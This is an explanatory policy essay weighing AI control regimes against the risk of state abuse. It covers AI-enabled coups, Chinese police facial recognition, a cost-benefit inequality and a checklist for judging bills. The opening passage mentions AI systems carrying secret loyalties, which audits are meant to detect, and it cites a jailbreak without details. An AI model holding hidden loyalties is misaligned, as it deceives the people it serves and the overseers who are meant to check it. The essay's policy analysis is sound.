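The argument is based on how coups work rather than on data, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. It also assumes AI that can do nearly all the work of the people it replaces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that anyone who claims concentrated power would lead to permanent loss of control has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's explanation is that the people who would normally refuse to take part would no longer be needed.

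They recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several organisations that can check each other. But a government that banned private frontier AI while keeping a secret project of its own would create the third danger on their list.

Money could concentrate power more gradually. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers this risk. One expert pointed out that people with more capital than they can usefully reinvest tend to buy land and mines, so the effects would spread well beyond software.

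### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The evidence is better for facial recognition, a less advanced technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether it helps the Chinese government suppress unrest. They gathered 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, almost 3 million government purchasing contracts, and records of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI.

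They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more of it. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly the size of a large county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much figures vary, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy more of it in places prone to unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much the same kind of weather increased unrest in places with more and less police AI.

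One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and its margin of error runs from almost nothing to about half. The data also come from news reports, and police who are good at surveillance may also be good at keeping unrest out of the news. The pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which is some evidence against this.

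The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a restless area, a company produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better AI, some of which went abroad. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

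This is good evidence that governments can use unrestricted AI against their own people, but it gives little support for limits on training frontier models, because the systems in the study were far simpler. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would not restrict such tools. A ban on police use of facial recognition would address the problem much more directly.

Democracies are also at risk. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the type of government did not reliably predict which systems had features that enable authoritarian control, such as huge linked databases and gaps in oversight. It also found that systems could do harm without being advanced or accurate.

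### The choice as an inequality

The considerations so far fit into one comparison. Outsiders should prefer the regime if their expected harm is lower with it than without it:

p(1 − e)L + aA + C < pL + uA

Here p is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the regime, and L is the harm it would do. The regime removes a share e of that chance. A is the harm from a serious abuse of power, which has a chance a of happening with the regime and u without it. C stands for everyday costs, such as higher prices and delayed medicines. The inequality simplifies to:

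peL > (a − u)A + C

In words, the catastrophe avoided must outweigh the *additional* risk of abuse plus the everyday burdens. Counting only a, the chance that the state will abuse its powers, ignores the abuse that would have happened anyway.

We can see which disagreements matter by counting a catastrophe as 100 units of harm, a year of serious abuse as half a unit, and the everyday harms as half a unit in total. These weights are again illustrative, as are the beliefs in the table, except for the two chances of catastrophe, which come from a project described below.

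| Belief | p | e | a − u | Years of abuse | Harm avoided | Harm added | Better with the regime? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe is fairly likely | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 4 | 6.0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | 0.12% | 30% | +10 points | 4 | 0.04 | 0.7 | No |
| The regime would barely work | 20% | 2% | +10 points | 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| Abuse is likely but would end | 20% | 30% | +30 points | 4 | 6.0 | 1.1 | Yes |
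| Abuse is likely and would last | 20% | 30% | +30 points | 60 | 6.0 | 9.5 | No |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely, but unrestricted AI would bring more abuse | 0.12% | 30% | −10 points | 60 | 0.04 | −2.5 | Yes |

The widest disagreement is over p. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. That is about 170 times the sceptics' figure of 0.12 percent, which came mostly from people with strong forecasting records. These forecasts date from 2023, so both groups may think differently now, but few disputes about courts or sunset clauses could affect the expectation more than a gap that large.

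For people between those extremes, whether the regime is worthwhile can depend on how long any abuse would last before it was reversed. Under the beliefs in the first row, which assume four years, the regime is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 2.3 percent. If abuse would last 60 years, the chance has to be above about 12 percent.

The last row shows why people with the same fear can take opposite sides on a regime. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, records seven speakers who worried that concentrated AI would let a few organisations or states control whole populations, perhaps permanently. People who expect companies or secret government projects to do this will see a regime as protection, while those who expect the regulators to do it will see the regime as the threat.

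The pandemic gives some reason to doubt that a government has to accept more abuse to make a control more effective. *Worth the Sacrifice?*, by Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and Covid death rates. However, governments that silence journalists may also under-report deaths, and surveillance would probably do more to find hidden computers than silencing the press did to stop a virus.

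### What to look for in a proposal

Most people can do little to settle p, but they can read a bill. Five kinds of evidence should change expectations about a particular regime:

| Evidence | Case that supports it | Case that complicates it | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is exempt | Iran's open lines for officials and loyalists | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, unequal but probably useful | Fairly strong |
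| Whether officials publish reasons | Secrecy around American bomb tests | The drug lag, which happened under public rules | Moderate |
| Who can appeal | Ohio's profit-making liquor courts | The uranium miners' failed lawsuits | Weak on paper, moderate where people have won |
| What data on harm exist, and who collects them | The discovery of illegal CFC-11 | The government's own study of uranium miners | Strong if outsiders can publish |
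| When the powers lapse | The English Licensing Act | The lapse in radiation compensation | Moderate |

An exemption is most worrying when it covers the people who enforce the rule. Letting hospitals keep using a restricted model is like letting asthma patients keep their CFC inhalers for a while. But readers should expect considerably less from a regime that lets the security services keep one, or lets a minister choose who else may. If a bill never mentions the armed forces, it is worth asking its sponsors directly whether they are exempt.

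Published reasons are useful only if they are specific enough to check. Anthropic's account of the jailbreak in Fable met this standard, and the government's did not. Officials can fairly withhold the details of a dangerous technique, but they can name the rule they applied and the kind of harm they expect.

Customers and employees need the right to appeal an order, as well as the company that receives it, because the company may prefer to keep on good terms with the government, as Anthropic did. A court should also be able to suspend an order while it decides, because a ruling that takes two years would come too late to save a small business. The best evidence that appeals work is a ruling against the government that the government then obeyed. But strong courts can also do harm. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts made governments withdraw quarantine and testing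 rules that were useful against the virus, and a judge could make the same mistake by lifting a needed restriction on a dangerous AI model.

Collection of data on harm has to start before the regime does, or there will be no baseline for comparison. An AI agency could record how long each decision takes, how often it refuses small and large applicants, what happens to prices, and whom it prosecutes. Someone other than the agency should be able to publish the results, as scientists did with their measurements of illegal CFC-11 emissions. Radon measurements in uranium mines did little to help the miners, because the researchers had agreed not to alarm them.

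The last thing to check is whether the controls end if nobody acts. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them, whereas the limits in MIRI's draft treaty would continue. Kolvani and colleagues found that many countries still had emergency measures with no declared time limit more than a year into the pandemic. An expiry date should apply to officials' powers but not to compensation for people they have harmed. Expiry dates also carry a risk, which grows with p, that a deadlocked legislature will let a necessary control lapse.
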